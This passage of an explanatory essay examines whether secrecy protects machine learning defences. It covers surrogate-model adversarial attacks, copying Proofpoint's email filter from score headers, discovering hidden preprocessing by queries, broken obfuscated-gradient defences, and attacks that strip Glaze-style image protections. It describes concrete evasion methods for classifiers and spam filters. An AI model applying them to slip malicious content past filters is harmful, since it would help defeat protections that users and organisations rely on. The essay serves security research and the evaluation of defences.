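MetaMind's model classified about 95% of ordinary digits correctly, and the first surrogate only 81%, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 84.24% of the surrogate's adversarial examples. Another surrogate started from 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad. It was right only 67% of the time, but MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of its adversarial examples. The surrogate's internal design also made fairly little difference, so the attacker did not have to guess how the hidden model worked.

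Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's misclassified 88.94%, after only 800 queries to each. With some refinements and 2,000 queries, Google's rate rose to 97.72%.

These tests are now a decade old, and handwritten digits are an easy target. The changes were also large. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), an ε of 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 grey levels. People can still read a digit with that much noise, but they would notice the noise at once in most photographs.

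Some later attacks need no surrogate. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduces one that starts with a heavily altered picture that the hidden model gets wrong, then gradually reduces the alteration while checking that the model still gets it wrong. Such attacks need only the model's final verdict, but they make many queries. If the target is a security filter, each query it flags as harmful may bring the attacker closer to losing the account. Debenedetti (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, says earlier measurements left out this risk.

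### Proof Pudding: a copy of an email filter

Researchers have also copied a classifier that a company had trained for its own product. Proofpoint sells an email filter to organisations, and versions up to September 2019 wrote the filter's scores into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. According to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, an attacker could collect these scores, build a copy of the model, and study the copy to learn how to write emails that score better, with the aim of getting malicious emails delivered. MITRE's underlying record, *CVE-2019-20634*, links to a code repository called Proof-Pudding and to slides from the 2019 DerbyCon security conference.

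A filter is much easier to copy if it reveals scores rather than just verdicts. Suppose a filter gave each of 1,000 words a fixed number of points and added them up. An attacker could learn every word's points from the scores of 1,001 emails, one containing none of the words and 1,000 containing one word each. A verdict would show only whether the total was above the threshold. Proofpoint's model was presumably more complicated, but an attacker who sees scores can still tell whether a change helped, even if the email would have been blocked either way.

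INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the vulnerability's severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The official description doesn't report how many malicious emails got through, so the case is better evidence that outsiders could copy a commercial filter than that the copy did much damage. Proofpoint could remove the scores from the headers without changing the filter, but a sender who has a mailbox behind the filter could still see which emails arrive.

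### Finding the hidden steps before the classifier

A classifier is usually part of a larger system that may crop, shrink or compress a picture before classifying it, and outsiders don't know how the system does this. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much this hidden preprocessing hampers attackers who see only the system's decisions.

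Preprocessing hampers attackers a lot if they ignore it. One attack needed an average change of 3.6 to fool a classifier directly, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. The same attack needed 16.5 when the system first shrank pictures from 1,024 to 224 pixels per side by keeping some pixels and discarding the rest.

The difference arose because the classifier now used only about one pixel in 21, while the attack still changed all of them. Changing 21 times as many pixels by the same amount makes the total change √21, or about 4.6, times as large, and 3.6 × 4.6 is about 16.5. An attacker who knew how the system shrank pictures could leave the discarded pixels alone, and needed a change of only 3.7. In the worst case that Sitawarin and colleagues report, an unknown preprocessing step made an attack about seven times less effective. More queries would not have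 helped, because attacks made without knowledge of the preprocessing stopped improving after around 10,000 queries.

The attacker can, however, find out what the system does by guessing and checking:

1. Find two pictures that differ by one grey level in one pixel but receive different verdicts. This takes about 40 queries. Both pictures are so close to the classifier's boundary that almost any further change it can see will probably alter one of the verdicts.
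2. Guess a preprocessing step, such as shrinking to 224 pixels by a particular method.
3. Change the two pictures only in ways that this step would erase, and submit them again. If the guess is right, the classifier receives exactly what it received before, so the verdicts stay the same. If the guess is wrong, some of the change probably gets through and alters a verdict.
4. Repeat with new changes to confirm the guess, or try another one.

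Sitawarin and colleagues tested this on models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, because they could check their answers against the published settings. They needed an average of 52 queries to identify how a system cropped pictures, 70 to identify its compression, and 632 to identify how it shrank pictures when the final size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels. An attacker who considered only the fourteen common combinations of size and shrinking method (seven sizes and two methods) needed about 49. In Shannon's terms, a secret with fourteen possible values is a key of less than four bits.

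This attack finds only the preprocessing steps that the attacker thinks of trying, and knowing a step does not always help. When the preprocessing was a compression program based on a neural network, an attack that aimed for a particular wrong answer needed a change of 78.6 if the attacker didn't know about the program and 75.8 if the attacker did. Without preprocessing, it needed a change of 19.1. The program itself seems to have obstructed the attack, and keeping it secret would have added little.

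### Defences that only hid the gradient

A defence can depend on hiding something even when attackers have the complete model. Many of the strongest attacks follow the gradient, so a classifier whose gradient is useless will appear to resist them. The classifier still makes mistakes, and an attacker may find them another way.

The 2016 experiments already showed a sign of this. Papernot and colleagues used adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on correctly labelled adversarial examples. When they trained with changes of up to 0.15 and then attacked with changes of 0.3, examples made with the classifier's own gradient fooled it in 10.12% of cases, but examples made with a surrogate fooled it in 38.54%. The attack with the surrogate used less information about the classifier, so its greater success suggests that the classifier's own gradient was misleading. When they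 trained with changes of 0.3 instead, examples made with the surrogate fooled the classifier in only 1.31% of cases.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed results against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences depended on hiding the gradient, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partly. They could not refute the claims for the other two, which used adversarial training.

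One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel usually produces the same row, so the encoding changes only in sudden jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to get the classifier's answer, but replaced it with a smooth approximation to calculate whether to brighten or darken each pixel. The resulting directions were slightly wrong, but accurate enough for the attack to work over many rounds of changes.

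Other defences used randomness. One rescaled each picture to a random size and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its developers had said it was computationally impossible to attack a large number of these. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a random sample of the combinations and found changes to a picture that fooled the classifier under nearly any of them.

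The table compares four of the defences under the developers' own attacks and the new ones.

| Defence | What it does to the picture | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns brightness into steps | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses it or rebuilds it, for example from patches of other pictures | Over 60% | 0% |
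| Random rescaling | Changes its size and position each time | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Rebuilds it with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

PixelDefend resembles the purifiers that remove Glaze's changes, except that here the defender uses the generative model to clean up what the attacker submits.

### Testing as if the attacker knew

After several such failures, Carlini and colleagues wrote a guide to testing defences. They cite Kerckhoffs, as well as Saltzer and Schroeder, and tell developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They consider it unreasonable to expect an algorithm to stay secret, even if the attacker has only black-box access.

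They do allow a defence to keep a small amount of information secret, like a cipher's key, but the secret should meet two conditions. The developer must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and attackers must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random choices made afresh for each input can qualify if attackers know how the system makes them but not the results. A fixed list of random numbers added to the classifier's output would not qualify, because an attacker could recover it by subtracting the expected output from the one they received. The fixed pattern in the invented image protection fails for the same reason.

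The guide's main requirement is testing with adaptive attacks. Developers should study why existing attacks fail against their defence, then design new ones that get around the obstacle. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for tests in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. Developers have to argue that no attack will succeed, and a single successful attack refutes that claim, so the strength of their evidence depends on how hard they have tried to break the defence.

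They also ask developers to publish their code and trained models. Only four of the nine defences from 2018 came with complete code, and Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. The missing code made a good deal of extra work for the attackers, but they still broke the defences.

The advice changed how developers tested their defences, but had less effect on how robust those defences were. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no developers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what had been claimed. Most were no more robust than an undefended classifier.

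The developers had often tested their defence with an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier one, without changing the attack enough to suit the new defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so they concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated. One of the defences was designed to hide the gradient, two years after Athalye and colleagues had warned against relying on hidden gradients.

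All thirteen defences failed, but the team had picked them for variety, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate of defences in general. The team did choose the defences before knowing the results, and reported on all of them. They also left open whether some of the ideas behind the defences could work in another form.

In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues reported a similar outcome for language models, where many defences that had looked strong in their developers' tests failed against adaptive attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still follows the 2019 guidance and warns that a defence that works only against black-box attacks may depend on obscurity. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says the cycle of new defences and successful attacks continues. It says adversarial training still holds up in tests, but becomes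 impractical for large models, protects only against the kinds of change used in training, and makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Whether a fully informed attacker is realistic

Few real attackers have a complete copy of the model they want to fool. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* adds that even the model's scores are unavailable in most real situations. A test that gives the attacker full access to the model may therefore make a defence look weaker than it would be in use.

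There is some evidence that keeping a defence's algorithm secret helps protect it. Sitawarin and colleagues cite findings that adding a little random noise to each input impeded all the attacks of the time that relied only on the classifier's verdicts, although defences that process the input first mostly fail against informed attackers. In a footnote, Athalye and colleagues concede that one defence they broke, which rebuilds pictures from patches, may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it rebuilds them.

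The usual reply is that a test should measure the defence, not the attacker's ignorance. If an uninformed attack fails, the classifier may be robust, or the attacker may only have lacked the right information. Protection that depends on the attacker's ignorance can disappear quickly. An attacker who didn't know how a system shrank its pictures needed a change more than four times as large as the change needed by one who did, but about fifty queries could be enough to learn the method. A defence that withstands an informed attacker will also withstand an uninformed one, but the reverse often doesn't hold.

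This is a good reason to test defences against informed attackers, but it doesn't mean that their success rates predict how well an outsider would do. When Athalye and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero, they proved that the adversarial examples existed and that someone with the model could find them. Finding out how long an outsider would need takes experiments like those on hidden preprocessing. Tramèr and Carlini have worked on both kinds of test.

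The guidance also allows tests to differ according to their purpose. Carlini and colleagues expect a study of a spam filter whose attackers can't access the model to look very different from a worst-case study of a self-driving car. Athalye and colleagues suggest that in any convincing test, the attacker must at least know the model's architecture and how the developers trained it, and be able to submit queries. The weights, the numbers the model learned in training, may stay secret.

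### Where the comparison with cryptography fails

If the weights are the only secret, they serve as a poor key. Replacing them means retraining the model, which can be expensive, and the new model may repeat many of the old one's mistakes. Adversarial examples often work on several models, even ones with different designs and training data. Attackers also don't need the exact weights, as the surrogates of MetaMind's model showed.

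An attacker who also has the weights is stronger than the one Kerckhoffs had in mind. He assumed that the enemy lacked the key, since no cipher is secure once the enemy has it. Most defences against adversarial examples have no key to withhold, so their developers have to hope that the classifier makes few exploitable mistakes.

Random choices made for each input are closer to a key, but they protect much less than a key does, because the attacker doesn't have to guess them exactly. With random rescaling, a picture that fools the classifier at most sizes and positions will probably also fool it at the size and position chosen next.

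These defences usually have no hardness assumption behind them either. Unlike predicting a pseudorandom function, finding an adversarial example normally doesn't solve any other hard problem, so the difficulty of such problems gives no reason to expect attackers to fail. A computer has also already learned the classifier from examples, and it would be surprising if another computer could not learn much of it from the classifier's answers.

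Developers can prove that some classifiers are robust, but Carlini and colleagues point out that these proofs differ from cryptographic ones. They typically show that no change smaller than ε will fool the classifier on the pictures the developers have checked, but they don't cover new pictures that users submit. Many are stronger than cryptographic proofs in one respect, because they don't depend on an unproven assumption. But they often guarantee much less robustness than the best unproven defences appear to have.

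The two fields also define success differently. One of the two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not refute was a classifier that kept 47% accuracy when attackers could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. An ordinary classifier is about 95% accurate on unaltered pictures. That was a good result for the field, but an attacker who can try several pictures will soon find one that works. A company can replace its secret cipher with AES, but if it publishes its secret filter, it has no public filter of comparable strength to switch to.

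## What secrecy still buys

The Glaze team says on its website that it kept the code closed "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks", and admits that the program is "not a permanent solution". The team hopes to protect artists until laws and regulations catch up, which may take years. It also describes Nightshade as a deterrent, and a deterrent can be useful even if some people get past it.

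This argument has some force because attackers differ in skill. Many mimics are home users who train a ready-made image generator on an artist's pictures and wouldn't know how to design an attack. The code might also help a skilled attacker. She could guess what an original picture looked like, calculate what Glaze would do to it, and correct her guess until the result matched the picture the artist had posted. If she had only the app, each trial would take about a minute and she would learn little about how to correct her guess.

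Copy protection on DVDs relied on a similar difference in skill, as Pavlovic explains in *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011). Each disc had to contain the key to be playable, so anyone who knew where to look could copy the film, but most buyers didn't know. The encryption was also so weak that a computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key by trial and error in 18 seconds, but that attack seemed too obscure for everyday use. Then programmers who wanted to play DVDs on Linux computers wrote a program called DeCSS, and the industry spent years in court trying to stop its distribution.

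Once somebody shares a program that removes the protection from pictures, other people can use it without the skill to write it. Home users may not even need a special program now, since they can ask a general image model to denoise a protected picture.

### How long the protection lasted

Release dates and the dates of published attacks give a rough idea of how much time Glaze gained. For comparison, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested two older tools, Fawkes and LowKey, in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). Both tools alter a person's photographs so that a face recognition system trained on them fails to recognise that person in new, unaltered photographs. Shawn Shan was the lead author of both Fawkes and Glaze, but Fawkes was open source.

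| Tool | Released | What got past it | Time from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | MagFace, a face recognition model from March 2021 | 8 months |
| LowKey | January 2021 | A face recognition model based on CLIP, which OpenAI released in January 2021 | Less than a month |
| Glaze, early versions | March 2023 | IMPRESS, late 2023; Noisy Upscaling, June 2024 | About 9 months; 15 months |
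| Glaze 2.1 | After June 2024 | GLEAN, 2024; BridgePure, May 2025 | About half a year at most; less than a year |

The Glaze team disputes how well IMPRESS worked, so 15 months may be the fairer figure for the early versions. Both figures measure the time until somebody published a successful method. A mimic may have had one much earlier, since people who attack a protection for their own use have no reason to announce it. The models that Noisy Upscaling uses already existed when Glaze came out, so a mimic who thought of combining them could have removed the protection from pictures from the first day.

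The dates also don't show how much of the delay was due to secrecy. None of these methods used Glaze's source code, and the open-source Fawkes lasted about as long as Glaze did before IMPRESS. One comparison can't establish how much secrecy helped, especially as the tools do different jobs and more people may have tried to break one than the other. The protection didn't end for everyone on the day an attack appeared, because a mimic who trains on Glaze pictures without cleaning them may still get poor results.

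### The advantage of moving second

An altered photograph has to withstand every attack developed after it is posted. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe this as a game played in rounds. In each round, a user alters and posts some photographs, and a company collects them. The company can then choose how to train its model, using photographs from any earlier round. If it finds a way past the first version of the tool that alters the photographs, it can train on those altered with that version and ignore all later photographs. Faces change slowly, so the old photographs remain useful for years.

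Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested tools that alter photographs to prevent facial recognition, using about 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. An ordinary model misidentified people who had protected their photographs in 55–77% of tests, compared with 8% for people who had not. The team then ran the tools on photographs of half the celebrities and trained the model to recognise each person both with and without the alterations. After that, the model misidentified protected people no more often than anyone else. The attacker needed pairs of original and altered photographs for training, but did not have to remove the alterations from any collected photographs.

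Someone who waited for a better model needed no pairs. Version 1.0 of Fawkes, released in April 2021, made one model wrong every time but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. Updating the tool did not protect old photographs either. When people protected half their photographs with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0, the model that was always wrong against version 1.0 alone was wrong only 6% of the time. A single unprotected photograph could also greatly reduce the protection.

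The Glaze team cites this work when explaining its program's limits. Artists are in a somewhat better position than people trying to hide their faces, since a painter's style can change and a mimic may want her latest work. But if twenty old pictures are enough to copy her style, a new version of Glaze won't stop a mimic who has learned to remove the old version's protection from them.

Secrecy is more useful to the company that collects the pictures than to users. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that users can't see how the company trains its model, so they may never find out whether their protection worked.

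The operator of a filter has to choose it before attackers try to get past it, so attackers can adapt. But the operator can keep changing the filter, and requests that got past the old version may then fail. If keeping the design secret delays attackers by two weeks, an operator who changes the filter every week may stay ahead of them. A two-week delay does little for an artist whose picture will be online for ten years.

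### When hiding a system helps

In a 2002 paper on open and closed systems, Ross Anderson used a simple model to argue that secrecy might make no difference. Suppose that after t hours of testing and repair, attackers find the remaining faults at a rate of K/t, where K is a constant. Closing the code makes every search λ times slower. Attackers find faults more slowly, but t hours of testing now achieve only as much as t/λ hours did before. The attackers' rate is

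(1/λ) · K/(t/λ) = K/t,

which is the same as with open code. The two effects no longer cancel if the developers' own staff do all the testing with the code in front of them, because then secrecy slows only the attackers. They also don't cancel for pictures already online, which no repair can reach.

Peter Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) compares how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Hiding a defence works best against a first attack, and worst when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and share what they find. An image protection that anyone can run at home is close to the worst case because attackers can experiment unnoticed, whereas the operator of a filter at least sees the attempts against it.

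Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, add the choice of what to attack. In their model, good hackers report the faults they find and bad hackers exploit them. Examining an open system is free, but examining a closed one has a cost, k. Bad hackers generally expect larger rewards, so more of them are willing to accept that cost. Park and Park prove that if there are enough hackers, a bad hacker is more likely to find the first fault in a closed system than in an open one.

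The simplest version of their model, with two hackers and two systems, also shows when secrecy can work. If two equally skilled hackers both examine the open system, each has an even chance of winning a reward V, so each expects V/2. A hacker who switches to the closed system wins for certain but receives only V − k, where k is the cost of examining it. Switching pays only if V is greater than 2k, so a closed system may escape attack if k is more than half the reward. Glaze has trouble meeting this condition because producing pairs is nearly free, although the reward for copying one little-known artist may be small too.

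The result depends on at least some good hackers being able to examine open systems at no cost. It also covers only who finds a fault first, not what happens afterwards. For most software, an early report from a good hacker leads to a repair that protects everyone who installs it. The researchers who attacked Glaze with IMPRESS and Noisy Upscaling reported their findings to Glaze's developers, but the update could protect only pictures that artists had not yet posted.

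Pavlovic also treats security as a game. He compares an algorithm to a player's general type and a key to the cards in her hand. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that opponents know the type but can't see the cards, whereas obscurity tries to hide both. Pavlovic assumes that attackers can get the code anyway, because reverse engineering is usually easy. He hopes for systems that are hard to invent a successful attack against, even for someone who has read the code, but leaves how to build them to future work. Image protections are poor candidates, because the simple idea of training a network on before-and-after pairs works against many of them.

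He also suggests that defenders learn about their attackers. In a toy game about territory, the defender gives up a little ground to lure the attacker in and observe him, and eventually wins as long as the attacker keeps taking the bait. A filter's operator can do something similar by studying suspicious requests, but the Glaze team can't because its app runs offline.

### When people have to guess the rule

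Keeping a classifier secret can also harm its owner by confusing honest users. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) consider a bank that decides who gets a loan. The bank sets its requirements expecting applicants to try to improve their scores. If it keeps the rule secret, applicants have to learn it from other people's results. In Germany, for example, a public campaign collected people's data to try to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score.

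Suppose applicants' true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those who score at least 0 are creditworthy. Anyone can raise their score by up to 2 points, so the bank sets the pass mark at 2, which only creditworthy applicants can reach. If applicants wrongly believe the pass mark is 1.9, those who start between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores only to 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 do nothing because they think they already pass. Both groups fail, and together they make up 48% of all applicants. If applicants believe the pass mark is 2.1, the only creditworthy ones who fail are the 4% of all applicants who start between 0 and 0.1 and give up because they think they can't pass.

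Ghalme and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the bank's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. Let E be the share of applicants whose result depends on whether they know the rule. The team proves that all of them would be accepted if they knew it and rejected if they had to guess. Some are creditworthy (a share a) and the others are not (a share b), so

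E = a + b and price = a − b = E − 2b.

If the bank published its rule, it would wrongly accept everyone in group b, so b can't be larger than the published rule's error rate, e. The price is therefore at least E − 2e, and secrecy is certain to hurt the bank if

E > 2e.

If a bank's rule would be wrong about 5% of applicants when published, keeping it secret hurts the bank if secrecy changes the result for more than 10% of them. Secrecy can also hurt below that level, if it makes more correct results wrong than wrong results correct. If it corrects more results than it makes wrong, it helps the bank. This could be true of an abuse filter, if few honest users need to adapt to it and most of the people its secrecy keeps out are abusers.

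In a simulation much like the pass-mark example, Ghalme and colleagues found that secrecy raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few results. The increase was still about 30 points after around 100 results, although applicants' guesses were nearly right by then. In an experiment with 20,222 records from the lending site Prosper, the increase fell from about 9 points to about 4 when each applicant had seen 4,096 results. When applicants had seen very few results, roughly half of the creditworthy ones lost loans they would otherwise have received, so secrecy was hardest on people with few contacts to learn from. The experiment used real loan data but simulated the applicants' attempts to improve their scores.

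### Making outputs harder to learn from

If attackers learn from a defence's outputs, its developer can try to make those outputs harder to get or less informative. Wang and colleagues, who built BridgePure, recommend that protection services check who owns a picture before protecting it. They suggest a registry in which each artist proves ownership of their work and registers one style. Nobody else could register that style, and artists could protect only pictures that matched their registered style.

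A mimic could then no longer just upload a few of the painter's unprotected works. He would have to register as an artist himself, with a handful of his own paintings, or find a registered artist willing to help. Either may be enough to defeat the defence, since a bridge trained on ten Monets also removed the visible protection from a living artist's work. Honest artists would also have to go through reviews, and those who work in several styles or share a genre with others might not qualify.

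Wang and colleagues also advise against offline apps, because developers can't control how people use them. The Glaze team gives free invitations to WebGlaze, the browser version, to human artists who ask and don't use generative AI. To use WebGlaze, an attacker would have to pose as an artist or borrow an account, but at present he can download the app instead. Withdrawing the app would leave existing copies in use and require artists to send their pictures to a server. The team would also have to pay for more computing. At the speed measured for the original Glaze, a million pictures would take about 20,000 hours on one graphics card.

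A limit on queries works only if attackers need more queries than honest users do. For image protections, attackers often need fewer. An artist may want to protect 200 pictures, while five paintings were enough to train a bridge against Glaze. Even if an attacker needed 500 pairs, collecting ten a day would take only fifty days. The computation would probably be a greater obstacle than the queries, since Wang and colleagues trained their bridges for paintings on four high-end graphics cards.

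Query limits are more useful for a text watermark that takes 30,000 queries to learn. At 100 queries a day per account, an attacker would need 300 days with one account or 30 days with ten. The main difficulty would then be opening the accounts without the company linking them.

A filter's operator can make the algorithm harder to work out by returning verdicts instead of scores. In the invented filter that gives each of 1,000 words a fixed number of points, an attacker can work out every word's points from 1,001 scores. If each word could have any of 1,000 values, an attacker who saw only verdicts would need about ten well-chosen emails per word, or roughly 10,000 in all. Needing that many emails is a useful obstacle if the operator watches for suspicious senders. But verdicts also make it harder for honest senders to work out why the filter blocked an email. An image protection can't return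 less detail in this way, because its output is the picture itself.

If an operator adds fresh random noise to each score, an attacker has to average a hundred times as many scores to reduce the noise's effect to a tenth. For image protections, Wang and colleagues suggest secret settings or random seeds, which would prevent an attacker from reproducing a public method exactly. But they don't test this, and their bridge easily handled a tool that picked one of five methods at random. To help, a seed would have to change the protection in ways that a network couldn't learn from other examples.

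Giving each user a different secret key would protect users better. An attacker would then need before-and-after pairs made with the victim's key, which might be available if, for instance, she had posted the same painting with and without protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that existing face protections do not achieve this and that designing one that does is an open problem. Different keys may still produce similar changes, because the changes have to mislead the same kinds of model. Even a perfect system of keys would not stop an attacker who waited for a better model.

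### What secrecy costs

Closed code makes a protection harder for friendly researchers to test. Glaze 2.1 runs only on Windows and macOS, so Wang and colleagues processed the paintings for their test on a laptop. They could still attack Glaze, but they couldn't examine why it failed or easily test variations. Park and Park count legal threats as part of what makes a system closed, since the risk of a lawsuit discourages honest researchers more than criminals. The makers of the SDMI watermarks and the MIFARE Classic card tried to use the law against researchers who had already broken their systems.

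Artists have even less information than researchers. They can see whether Glaze spoils a picture, but not whether it will stop a mimic. The Glaze website lists two known attacks, IMPRESS and Noisy Upscaling, but does not mention GLEAN or BridgePure. The team is frank about the program's limits in general, but an artist who reads only that page would not learn that researchers have published attacks on version 2.1.

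An artist who overestimates the protection may post work she would otherwise have kept offline. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues make the same point about photographs, arguing that a tool that gives people false confidence can leave them with less privacy than no tool at all.

Testing is most valuable before artists start using a new version, since nobody can fix the protection on a picture after someone has copied it. The developers could give the code to a few independent researchers in confidence, much as the US government did with the Skipjack cipher, and publish their findings. Artists would still have to trust the reviewers, but they would have an outside estimate of how well the program works before deciding what to post.
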